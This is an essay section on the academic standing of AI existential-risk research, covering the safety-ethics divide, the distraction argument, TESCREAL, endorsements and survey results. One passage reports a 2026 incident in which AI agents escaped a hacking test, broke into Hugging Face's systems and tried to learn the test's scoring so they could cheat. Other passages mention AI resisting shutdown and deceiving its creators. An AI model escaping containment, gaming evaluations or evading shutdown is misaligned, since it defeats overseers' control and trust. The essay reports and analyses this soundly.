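In the same study, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between the two traditions. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences: four on machine learning and AI, five on language processing, and three on ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems. They then searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. On 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the search found most of the relevant papers but also flagged 41% of the irrelevant ones as safety and 56% as ethics. They therefore had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

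They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety terms counted as pure safety, one with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and anything between as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed papers (9.5%). They labelled authors the same way, using the combined scores of their papers.

Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same community. Random pairing between two groups of roughly these sizes would give about half, so the separation looks large, but some of it comes from the method. A joint paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, pushes both co-authors towards the safety label, so co-authors tend to share a label partly because they wrote together. Somebody with only safety terms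 and somebody with only ethics terms could never have written a paper together, because its terms would count towards both of their records. The 17% of links that cross the divide must involve at least one author with a mixed record, whom the study counted on one side or the other.

Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also destroys this built-in agreement, so it can't show how much of the 83.1% is due to people's choices. Their table also shows less division, since 51% of authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists.

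According to the abstract, 5% of papers also account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Shuffling the community labels only lowered the figure to 86.4%, so most of this concentration is a feature of the whole network, which a few prolific people connect regardless of their community.

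A safety researcher and an ethics researcher had a 16.9% chance of being within five co-authors of each other, compared with 23.6% for two safety researchers and 15.0% for two ethics researchers. By this measure, the average ethics researcher was slightly closer to people in AI safety than to others in AI ethics.

Even a wide separation would not show that the communities dislike each other. Heart surgeons rarely write papers with dermatologists, because they work on different problems and go to different conferences. A study of hostility would need other evidence, such as whether referees from one community give lower scores to papers from the other. "Safety" is also far broader here than existential risk. The keyword list includes "guardrails", "testing" and "validation" as well as "existential risk", so a pure safety author may never have written about extinction. The data leave out preprints,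 internet forums and law and philosophy journals, where much of the argument about extinction takes place. They are useful evidence that people who write about harmful chatbots and people who write about algorithmic bias seldom work together at computer science conferences, but they provide very little evidence of what a law professor thinks of a colleague who works on existential risk.

### The distraction argument

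In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to the AI Now Institute's extract, published under the same title, talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Such talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, the institute's director, said that the group's letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation", which is very close to what Gieryn called boundary-work.

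The distraction argument also appears outside AI ethics, as when a group of AI professors made a similar case in Gizmodo. *Nature* had once been more sympathetic to people worried about AI. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* reports that the journal defended the "legitimate concerns" of Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking after an American think tank gave them a mocking "Luddite award" for their fears about AI.

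Price and Connelly (2023) replied within a month in *Nature and the Machines*. Matthew Connelly, a historian, was then director of the Cambridge centre that Price had helped to found. They argued that people can worry about both kinds of risk at once, and that the two are connected. If algorithms that addict people to their phones are contributing to a mental health crisis, for example, society will be less able to cope with any other threat. They also pointed out that many leading AI scientists were concerned about existential risk, and argued that *Nature* could not have had as much expert support for the opposite view, let alone enough to be certain of it. Since no institution yet existed to judge the danger, they thought such an influential journal had a special duty to be careful.

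In his later article Price also objected that the editorial, by likening the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand", questioned scientists' motives when it should have answered their arguments. This may have been the most damaging part for a junior researcher. *Nature* is one of the few journals that scientists in all fields read, and its editorial contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion. A sceptical member of a university committee could cite it without having read anything about alignment. Even *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that was unsympathetic to the people the editorial offended, said that the editorial dismissed the concerns "without engagement".

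The reply that people can worry about two things at once is more convincing for individuals than for budgets. If a public agency gives three of its ten AI fellowships to people who study extinction, researchers on bias can compete for only seven. If a private donor funds three additional fellowships instead, they can still compete for all ten. Much of the money for existential risk comes from the EA-linked donors described earlier, who would probably not have spent it on algorithmic fairness. Distraction is a more serious worry where the total is fixed, as with academic posts, a minister's time or a summit's agenda. Price accepts that time and money are finite, but thinks this is a reason to study the two kinds of risk together.

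When a department has only one vacancy, a colleague may vote against a candidate who works on existential risk because he would rather hire an expert on surveillance. That is an ordinary choice between subjects, not stigma, although it is just as disappointing for the candidate. If he also concludes from her topic that she doesn't care about victims of discrimination, he is judging her character.

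Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the distraction argument by asking three questions about each effect that critics blame on existential risk talk: whether it exists, whether the talk caused it and whether it distracts anyone from present harms. Critics claim, for example, that talk of doom creates hype and investment. Investment did rise, but Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted money, and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction. They accept that company statements could distract people if the statements discussed only imaginary future systems and explicitly played down current harms.

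Critics have a better case when they point to governments and international bodies. Roytburg and Miller observe that landmark international reports on AI safety have concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected fairness. They find the opposite in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which gives detailed guidance on fairness but doesn't address long-term catastrophe. Both communities have evidently had some success in getting governments to listen.

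### What frightening headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of the distraction argument. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

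The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm (by 0.18 points), the opposite of what a distraction effect would produce. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

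In the second experiment, however, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (adjusted P = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Overall, a few alarming headlines seem to have little effect on how seriously people take present harms.

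Participants in the Zurich study were members of the public on a paid survey site, answering questions straight after reading. They had no budget to divide and could rate both kinds of risk highly. Research councils and journal editors have limited money and pages, so they can't support everything they rate highly. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the same distinction. It treats the Zurich result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open whether existential risk talk influences funding, regulation or the choice of experts. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

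Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Hoes announced the paper on social media by saying that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", and *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* expressed annoyance at the phrase. Hoes, a political scientist, used this common insult even though her own data had largely cleared existential risk talk of a frequent charge against it. She may only have wanted a catchy line, but her choice suggests how normal the phrase had become.

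### Where the ideas came from

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the origins of existential risk ideas. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism (using technology to enhance human beings), extropianism and cosmism (which look forward to new kinds of mind spreading through space), singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman AI), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, which DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that these beliefs motivate much of the race to build artificial general intelligence and descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. On this account, people who promise an AI utopia and people who warn of an AI apocalypse share the same intellectual roots.

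Ozy Brennan, who is sympathetic to several of the movements, accepts part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay will cause deaths. They disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting. Brennan thinks the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state.

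Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many people worry about advanced AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle other planets. Someone who expects AI to threaten everyone within thirty years also has reason to worry for people alive today, whatever she thinks about future generations. Torres also criticises these movements for their strange thought experiments, such as asking whether to torture one person to spare a vast number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan answers that analytic philosophers have always used repugnant examples to test principles, and rarely act on the conclusions.

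The history also can't settle whether the danger is real. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but researchers still use correlation. Origins matter more when judging a concept's values, and Grba makes this criticism well. He notes that Bostrom's founding 2002 essay defined existential risk to include a failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a peaceful and sustainable society that stopped developing new technology would count as the same type of disaster as nuclear war. A critic can fairly say that this builds a particular idea of progress into the concept. The objection doesn't apply to researchers who mean extinction or a permanent loss of human control, although they may have to explain that they use the term more narrowly.

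Critics have applied the TESCREAL label to individual scientists. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes a post in which Gebru wrote that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had decided to align himself fully with the TESCREAL bundle. Her evidence was that he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited people like Bostrom. Almost anyone who writes a scholarly paper on AI and extinction has to cite Bostrom, if only to disagree with him, so a citation is weak evidence of belief. Bengio is eminent enough to withstand the remark, but it would be harder on a doctoral student in sociology whose examiner agreed with Gebru. The label implies a link to eugenics, which is among the worst associations a social scientist can have.

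### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics give two accounts of how warnings about existential risk serve industry, and the two don't fit together easily. The *Nature* editorial presents the warnings as good publicity that attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* argues that companies want regulation, as long as it suits them. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested that the US government should license those it trusted to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, who ran the rival Stability AI, called licences "a kinda moat", meaning a barrier to smaller competitors. Both accounts could be true, since a company could want weak rules on its current products and strict licences for newcomers. But if critics explain both opposition to regulation and support for it by the same motive, their theory is hard to disprove.

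Others see the warnings as a way to control the regulators' agenda. An article in Scientific American accuses company laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Price listed "pseudoscience" among his epistemic slurs, and readers could easily apply the label to university researchers who use the same methods. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms. They also note that companies talk a good deal about immediate harms that could hurt their brands, and that OpenAI's agreements restricting speech seem to cover harms of every kind. A company that wanted to use extinction warnings to hide biased products would presumably not restrict its staff from discussing extinction.

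*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the industry leaders who signed that May's statement on extinction believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. They didn't, and the article infers that most signatories had something less immediate in mind. That seems right, but someone can sincerely fear a system that is ten years away. A company may also believe, conveniently but perhaps correctly, that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a more careless rival.

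The companies also pay for a large share of alignment research. This is some evidence that their concern about risk is sincere, but they also benefit from the research, since a model that reliably does what its user wants is a better product and a safety team is useful in a hearing before Congress. Some critics use the term "safetywashing" for passing off ordinary progress on benchmarks as progress on safety. A company spending money on research that delayed or prevented a profitable release would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

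The 2026 calls to slow AI development are harder to explain as advertising. They came from the heads of several companies and from the employees who signed that year's open letter. A slowdown would cost the leading companies revenue, and advertisers do not normally ask the government to restrict their product. The calls fit better with the charge that companies want regulation to protect them from competitors, because a slowdown that applied to everyone would keep the current leaders ahead. The employees' letter is stronger evidence of sincerity than the chief executives' statements, since most employees have no say in strategy. But many of them presumably own shares in the companies and would also gain if the leaders stayed ahead. The calls do not prove that the warnings are true, but they make it much less plausible that insiders privately think them nonsense.

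The charge is weaker still against a philosopher or lawyer with no money from industry. Jecker complains that people in the technology industry have a conflict of interest and no formal training in ethics, and that its leaders are overwhelmingly white men without disabilities, which affects their ethical judgements. A moral philosopher at a public university has the training and no such conflict, although the point about demographics may well apply to him too. Industry money has also reached AI ethics. Jecker's article cites a Stanford analysis which found that authors with industry ties produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022. The press release about her article ends by praising a new university partnership in which Amazon and Nvidia are investing. If company links discredit scholars in one community, they should discredit scholars in the other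 too. It would be fairer to ask each author who paid for the work.

A critic can still say that an independent scholar unintentionally helps the companies by making their warnings respectable. The scholar can hardly disprove this, since it depends on how other people use her work. The same accusation now comes from the political right, as in Sacks's attack on Anthropic. A law professor who writes in favour of licensing AI developers could therefore hear from a left-leaning colleague that she is helping big companies, and from a Republican official that she is both attacking and helping them.

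### Attempts to join the two agendas

Several scholars have argued that the two communities need each other. Price cites the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where he was academic director and which has tried to cover both short-term and long-term risks since it opened in 2016. He argues that regulation has to deal with both, and that specialising in one could waste limited time and money. He also quotes a 2019 article in which Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh pointed out that decisions made now can limit later ones. For instance, a regulator that learns to inspect hiring software will have staff, legal powers and experience that it could use on more dangerous systems. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise argue that work on present harms can help prevent extinction.

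*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) instead examines how existing AI systems could make other existential dangers worse. Its argument doesn't depend on a superintelligent machine, the assumption many humanities scholars find least credible. The paper aims to "bridge the gap" between existential risk research and the digital humanities. However, one of its authors did the work as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory, so a suspicious colleague might see the paper as recruitment.

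Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark that tests both whether a model resists jailbreaks and whether it treats different groups fairly. They also suggest that ethics researchers who audit algorithms could use the interpretability tools that safety researchers have developed, and that safety researchers who want AI to follow human values could borrow methods from ethics for consulting the people affected. Conferences, they add, could require technical and social scientists to write papers together and could have mixed panels review them.

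They expect this to lower "the high social and professional cost of crossing the disciplinary divide". Their data show that collaboration across the divide is uncommon, but co-authorship records don't measure its social or professional consequences. The two standing complaints suggest how a bridging scholar could attract criticism from both sides. An ethics referee may see a paper that links biased algorithms to extinction as an attempt to use the urgency of present suffering to promote a speculative cause. A safety referee may find its social analysis too loose to test. If each referee on a mixed panel could veto a paper, bridging work would be harder to publish than work that stays on one side. Editors could reduce the problem by asking each referee to judge only the part of the paper they are qualified to assess.

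## How endorsements after 2023 changed the cost

A scholar criticized by both communities is better off if someone eminent shares her worry. Apart from Stuart Russell, few leading AI scientists had said publicly before 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. Since then Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the 2018 Turing Award, have led a series of warnings. Working on the subject probably harms a researcher's reputation less than it did, at least in computer science. But AI systems also improved enormously in the same years, so much of the change might have happened without these warnings.

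### What a famous name can do

When a Turing Award winner starts to fear extinction from AI, a computer scientist who thinks that fear shows poor judgement can either decide that the prizewinner's judgement has failed too or stop treating the fear as a sign of poor judgement. If he does the second, being associated with the fear also does less damage to junior researchers. Bengio seems to have felt a duty to use his standing. He told Turner, in *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don’t regulate AI*, that he needed to speak up because recognition for his scientific work gave his voice some weight.

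Silent sympathisers also learn from endorsements that others share their concern. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023, the organisers acknowledged that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They hoped to open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts were worried, so that each expert would know about the others and know that the others knew.

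Suppose ten members of a department privately take the risk seriously. The first will say so once one respected person has, the second once two people have, and so on up to the tenth. If no one else speaks, all ten stay silent. If one eminent person does, the first member follows, then the second, until all ten have spoken. But if everyone after the first needs one more person to have spoken than before, only the first member follows. Two departments with almost the same opinions could therefore respond very differently to the same letter.

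Junior researchers can now cite the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, instead of Bostrom. Gebru treated Bengio's references to Bostrom as evidence that he had joined a suspect movement, and a doctoral student who cited Bostrom could face the same charge. The report also offers less provocative vocabulary. Bengio has said that he prefers "loss of control" to "existential risk" because people could lose control of an AI system that doesn't destroy them.

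Endorsements from eminent researchers can fail to improve a subject's reputation. Julian Schwinger, who shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics, wrote papers on how cold fusion might work. When a journal rejected his work, he resigned from the American Physical Society in protest, and cold fusion's reputation did not recover. Endorsers may also come from the wrong field. Respondents to the UAP survey wanted reputable people in their own field to go first, and Bengio concedes in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he is not an ethics expert. A philosopher could accept everything he says about neural networks and still think him naive about what makes a future worth having.

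Eminent researchers can also express opinions that others can't safely express. Hinton and Bengio showed that people at the top of a field can believe AI poses an existential risk and keep their standing, but a lecturer on a three-year contract may doubt that she could do the same.

### The statements and who signed them

In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A few weeks later Hinton left Google and began to speak freely about the dangers. In May both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October they were listed first on a position paper that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. In November the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at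 Bletchley Park, and Bengio was commissioned to lead what became the International AI Safety Report.

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in 2026. A statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026, and Hinton, Bengio and others published a paper in September.

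The extinction statement's signatories included people with standing in other disciplines, such as the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, alongside hundreds of AI researchers and public figures. The position paper had about two dozen authors, and at least four worked mainly outside computer science: the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the public policy scholar Xue Lan. Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from late 2023, singles out Kahneman and Harari. These names are more useful to a law or philosophy candidate than Hinton's, although Tribe's signature doesn't mean that law professors in general agree with him.

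The documents also differ in whether they call for a policy. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 recommended no particular policy, so almost anyone who thinks the risk is real could sign it. A ban on superintelligence is a political demand, and a referee who opposes it may see an alignment paper that cites the call for a ban as part of a campaign. The International AI Safety Report is probably the safest of the group to cite, because it sets out evidence and disagreements without requiring readers to endorse anything.

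The May 2023 list also made it easy for critics to say that the warnings served industry, because Sam Altman and the heads of other leading AI companies came straight after Hinton and Bengio.

### How Bengio changed his mind

Until 2023, Bengio was one of the colleagues who didn't take AI risk very seriously. He supervised David Krueger's master's degree when Krueger was already very concerned about it, but he told Obsolete that he "didn't really pay too much attention".

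In 2019 Yoshua Bengio read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of machines more intelligent than they are. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that he understood the argument but thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that large benefits would come first. He also thought it would be hard to design safety measures for systems nobody had yet invented. He was glad that some people worked on safety, and carried on with his own research. He now suspects that researchers avoid thinking about such risks partly because they want to believe their work does good.

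When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then reasoned better than he had expected. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. TIME reports that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral" and that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

Bengio had already read an eminent colleague's endorsement in 2019, in Russell's book, but he didn't change what he worked on until a machine led him to expect human-level AI soon. By then he had the book's argument for why such AI might be hard to control, and he described combining that argument with his new expectation as "one plus one equals two". Endorsements may work on other people in the same delayed way, by giving them an argument that they ignore until something makes it urgent.

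His recollections are not entirely consistent. In April 2024 he told University Affairs, in *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, that for a long time "only a few nuts like me" had been urging care. In the earlier essay he wrote that it had never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous. The two remarks may concern different things, since he had long worried about discrimination, autonomous weapons and the power of large technology companies. People who change their minds also tend to give a neater account of the change afterwards.

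Bengio's colleagues had mixed reactions. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023) lists "taboos among AI researchers" as a subject of an October interview with him. In it, he said the most frequent reaction at Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, came from people worried about discrimination and human rights, who feared that talk of risks that sounded like science fiction would take attention from existing injustice. He could point to his work on the Montreal Declaration for responsible AI and with UNESCO, a record few junior alignment researchers have. He also spoke of "a lot of shouting" in the wider field, according to Fortune (2023), and told Turner that it is difficult "to go against your own church", meaning mainstream AI research.

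### Opinion before and after

The oldest useful baseline is *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom wrote that some people ignored the risks of superintelligent AI or considered them science fiction. Yet the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Apparently, expecting such machines within a working lifetime did not make it respectable to worry about them.

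The AI Impacts surveys have asked similar questions since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest round, gives their results on timing. AI Impacts carried out that round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the 2022 and 2023 answers on extinction.

| Fieldwork | Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median probability of extinction or similarly severe loss of power | Notable endorsements since the previous round |
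|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Not asked in this form | First round |
| Summer 2022 | 2059 | 5% | Russell's *Human Compatible* |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 5% | Pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google, extinction statement |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 10% | Position paper, Bletchley summit, Hinton's Nobel Prize |

The most famous endorsements and the release of ChatGPT both came between the second and third rounds. Researchers brought forward their expected date by 12 years, but their median estimate of the risk didn't change. We would expect this if the new systems had impressed them but the warnings hadn't. The estimate didn't double until the following year, when the best-known event was Hinton's prize.

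Opinion has moved only a little towards concern, although the median doubled from 5% to 10%. People answering such questions tend to choose round numbers, so the median can jump from one to another when only a few people change their answers. In the latest round 51% gave at least 10%, and the median would have fallen below 10% if another 2% of respondents had answered lower. The mean rose proportionally less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives it as 16.2% in 2023, from 1,321 people, and by December 2024 it had reached 18.3%.

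AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its latest survey round, received replies from about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. Its sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals it draws on. Critics of the earlier rounds objected to the wording and to AI Impacts' ties to effective altruism. As in the other surveys of AI researchers, a respondent could raise her estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 10% and think no better of colleagues who study it.

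Full lecture halls are an even worse guide to the subject's standing at Harvard. The Harvard paper reports answers to almost the same question from people who came to a public event there on AI existential risk. Before the event began, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers.

### Applicants, posts and money

Student demand has changed much more than survey responses have. Applications to MATS rose twentyfold over three years, and Transformer reports that the programme is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Saphra says that academic groups working on safety have no shortage of students.

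Students may be following the endorsers, but they also have financial reasons to apply. An average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and safety training can lead to a job at a company like that. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, partly joking, explained the attraction of mechanistic interpretability this way: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Supervisors who take up a subject because it brings in students and grants don't need a Turing Award winner's endorsement to do so.

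Counting publications wouldn't do much to settle whether the endorsements made existential risk work less damaging to researchers' reputations, since a sharp rise might come mostly from tests of chatbots' guardrails, which never did their authors much harm.

Some new institutions owe a good deal to individual endorsers. Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a safe AI able to oversee other systems, with $30 million, according to Fortune. Britain and the United States set up government institutes that test advanced models, and the Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report. LawZero and the government institutes give researchers employers who take the subject seriously, so a sceptical department has less power over them. A bad reputation among professors therefore does these researchers less harm, though the reputation itself may not improve.

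The endorsements have less effect for people who want to stay in a university, since a post at a government institute is of little use to a historian. Private donors were funding this work long before 2023, so the endorsements can't account for all of the money.

### The incidents of 2026

The 2023 endorsements do not seem to have made the subject lastingly respectable. According to a Bloomberg analysis published in Greek by Insider.gr in September 2026, the "doomers" seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, while attention went to AI's economic promise and economic dangers. This is a journalist's impression of public debate, and opinion within academic departments may have been different.

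In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 had joined the attack. They were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

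Sceptics had long complained that arguments about loss of control concerned machines nobody had built. Endorsements couldn't answer that complaint, but the break-in involved existing machines that had broken out of a test and into a real company's systems. This was still far from losing control of civilisation, and a sceptical engineer would be partly right to call it a badly isolated test. But a colleague who wanted to study how such things happen could now begin with a real incident instead of a thought experiment about paperclips.

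Another round of endorsements followed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned about these dangers, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at roughly half. Palisade admitted that it had found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams were over-represented. When marketing came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company paid her.

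AI researchers' opinions after the incidents are harder to establish. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published AI papers online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently about the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. With only 103 respondents, a figure of 40% could be wrong by about ten points either way, so it is compatible with no change from the last AI Impacts round, in which 34% preferred a slower pace. More than half would be a real increase if the two samples were comparable, but Cybernews seems to have offered an option to stop, and it's unclear how well its sample represents the field.

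The endorsements may have affected how academics interpreted new AI capabilities and accidents, even if those events were what persuaded the endorsers. Bengio, for example, signed after ChatGPT changed his mind. Without him and Hinton, more academics might have regarded a swarm of disobedient agents as only a software fault. We can't observe the past three years without the letters, but researchers could ask a department to assess a candidate's file with and without a mention of Hinton's support, which would at least isolate the effect of his name.

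### Who remained unpersuaded

In his late 2023 interview, Bengio guessed that the share of machine learning researchers paying attention to existential risk had risen from perhaps 0.1% to perhaps 5%. He thought that a majority still felt uncomfortable with the subject. Even by his estimate, existential risk remained a minority interest after the year's most famous endorsements. Newspaper readers may have lost interest as well. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, called the March letter "little more than a bump in the news cycle".

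Eminent scientists also disagreed with each other. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, wrote that AI researchers most often react to such prophecies by "face palming", so a sceptic on a hiring committee can quote a prizewinner too. The endorsements made the worry a respectable position in a dispute. That helps a candidate a good deal if the committee previously thought there was no dispute, but less if it had already picked the other side.

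Many researchers who accept the risk still give it low priority. In the latest AI Impacts round, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Existential risk ranked even lower in the UCL survey, at 3%. Researchers were also evenly split on pace, with 34% wanting faster progress and 34% slower. A colleague with these views could respect Hinton and still prefer to fund work on deepfakes.

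Bengio drew criticism from people who thought he had his priorities wrong. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* relays a journalist's account of a major AI conference at which Bengio warned that AI systems might deceive their creators. The journalist complained that he passed over fake videos already in circulation, chatbots' effects on mental health and the use of artists' work. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist, gave a keynote there called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?". Tufekci probably carries more weight than Bengio in a sociology department, so a doctoral student there who works on extinction risk may have gained a famous ally outside her field but also a famous critic within it.

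Dismissal continued even after the incidents. On 22 September 2026, Kohout (2026), an AI researcher writing for an Australian media company, invited readers of *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* to understand the latest warnings through the ideologies of the technology world. Insiders' beliefs are a fair subject, but this approach puts the question of why people say AI is dangerous before the question of whether they are right. Hinton's prize and Bengio's citations give a junior researcher little protection against this kind of criticism, because it is no longer about anybody's competence.

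## Differences between disciplines and career stages

Disciplines differ in what earns respect, what colleagues object to, and whether their journals will publish work on AI catastrophe. Hinton's support for this work, for example, means most to people who admire his research on neural networks, while philosophy and economics departments give credit for other things. First-hand accounts also vary by discipline. Philosophers have described the resistance they met in some detail, but the best-known economists have mostly explained why they took up the subject.

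### Philosophy

Philosophers earn standing mainly by publishing in selective journals, and several of these have accepted papers on AI risk. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for philosophers, economists and psychologists that closed in 2025, lists three by its staff in *Philosophical Studies* alone. One, by Elliott Thornley, is about the shutdown problem. An agent may have an incentive to avoid being switched off, but one rewarded for being off has a reason to press the button itself, and it is hard to find preferences that rule out both. A referee can check this argument without having an opinion on extinction. In another of the three, David Thorstad argues against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively. He also published criticism of the case for reducing existential risk in *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, two leading journals of moral philosophy.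 A list of publications leaves out rejections, so we can't tell from it how often referees turn such papers down.

Philosophers are used to strange thought experiments, so being accused of writing science fiction probably does less harm to a researcher's reputation among them than among engineers. They seem more likely to dislike the movement associated with the work, or to think the work isn't really philosophy.

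When Huw Price took up the subject, he was about to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, about as secure a position as an academic can have. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls sharing a taxi in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price didn't share Tallinn's pessimism, but he saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would survive the arrival of machines more intelligent than they are. When he took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, colleagues queued to shake Tallinn's hand, but they were thanking him for Skype.

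Price (2024), in *Calling Attention to Elephants*, describes a cooler reception for the topic itself. In February 2012 he arranged for a Cambridge policy centre to invite Tallinn to give a public lecture, and some of its staff worried that the subject was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series. As late as 2017, the existential risk centre that Price had helped found held a workshop with researchers it called its "mavericks", who worked on AI risk, geoengineering, nanotechnology risk and cold fusion.

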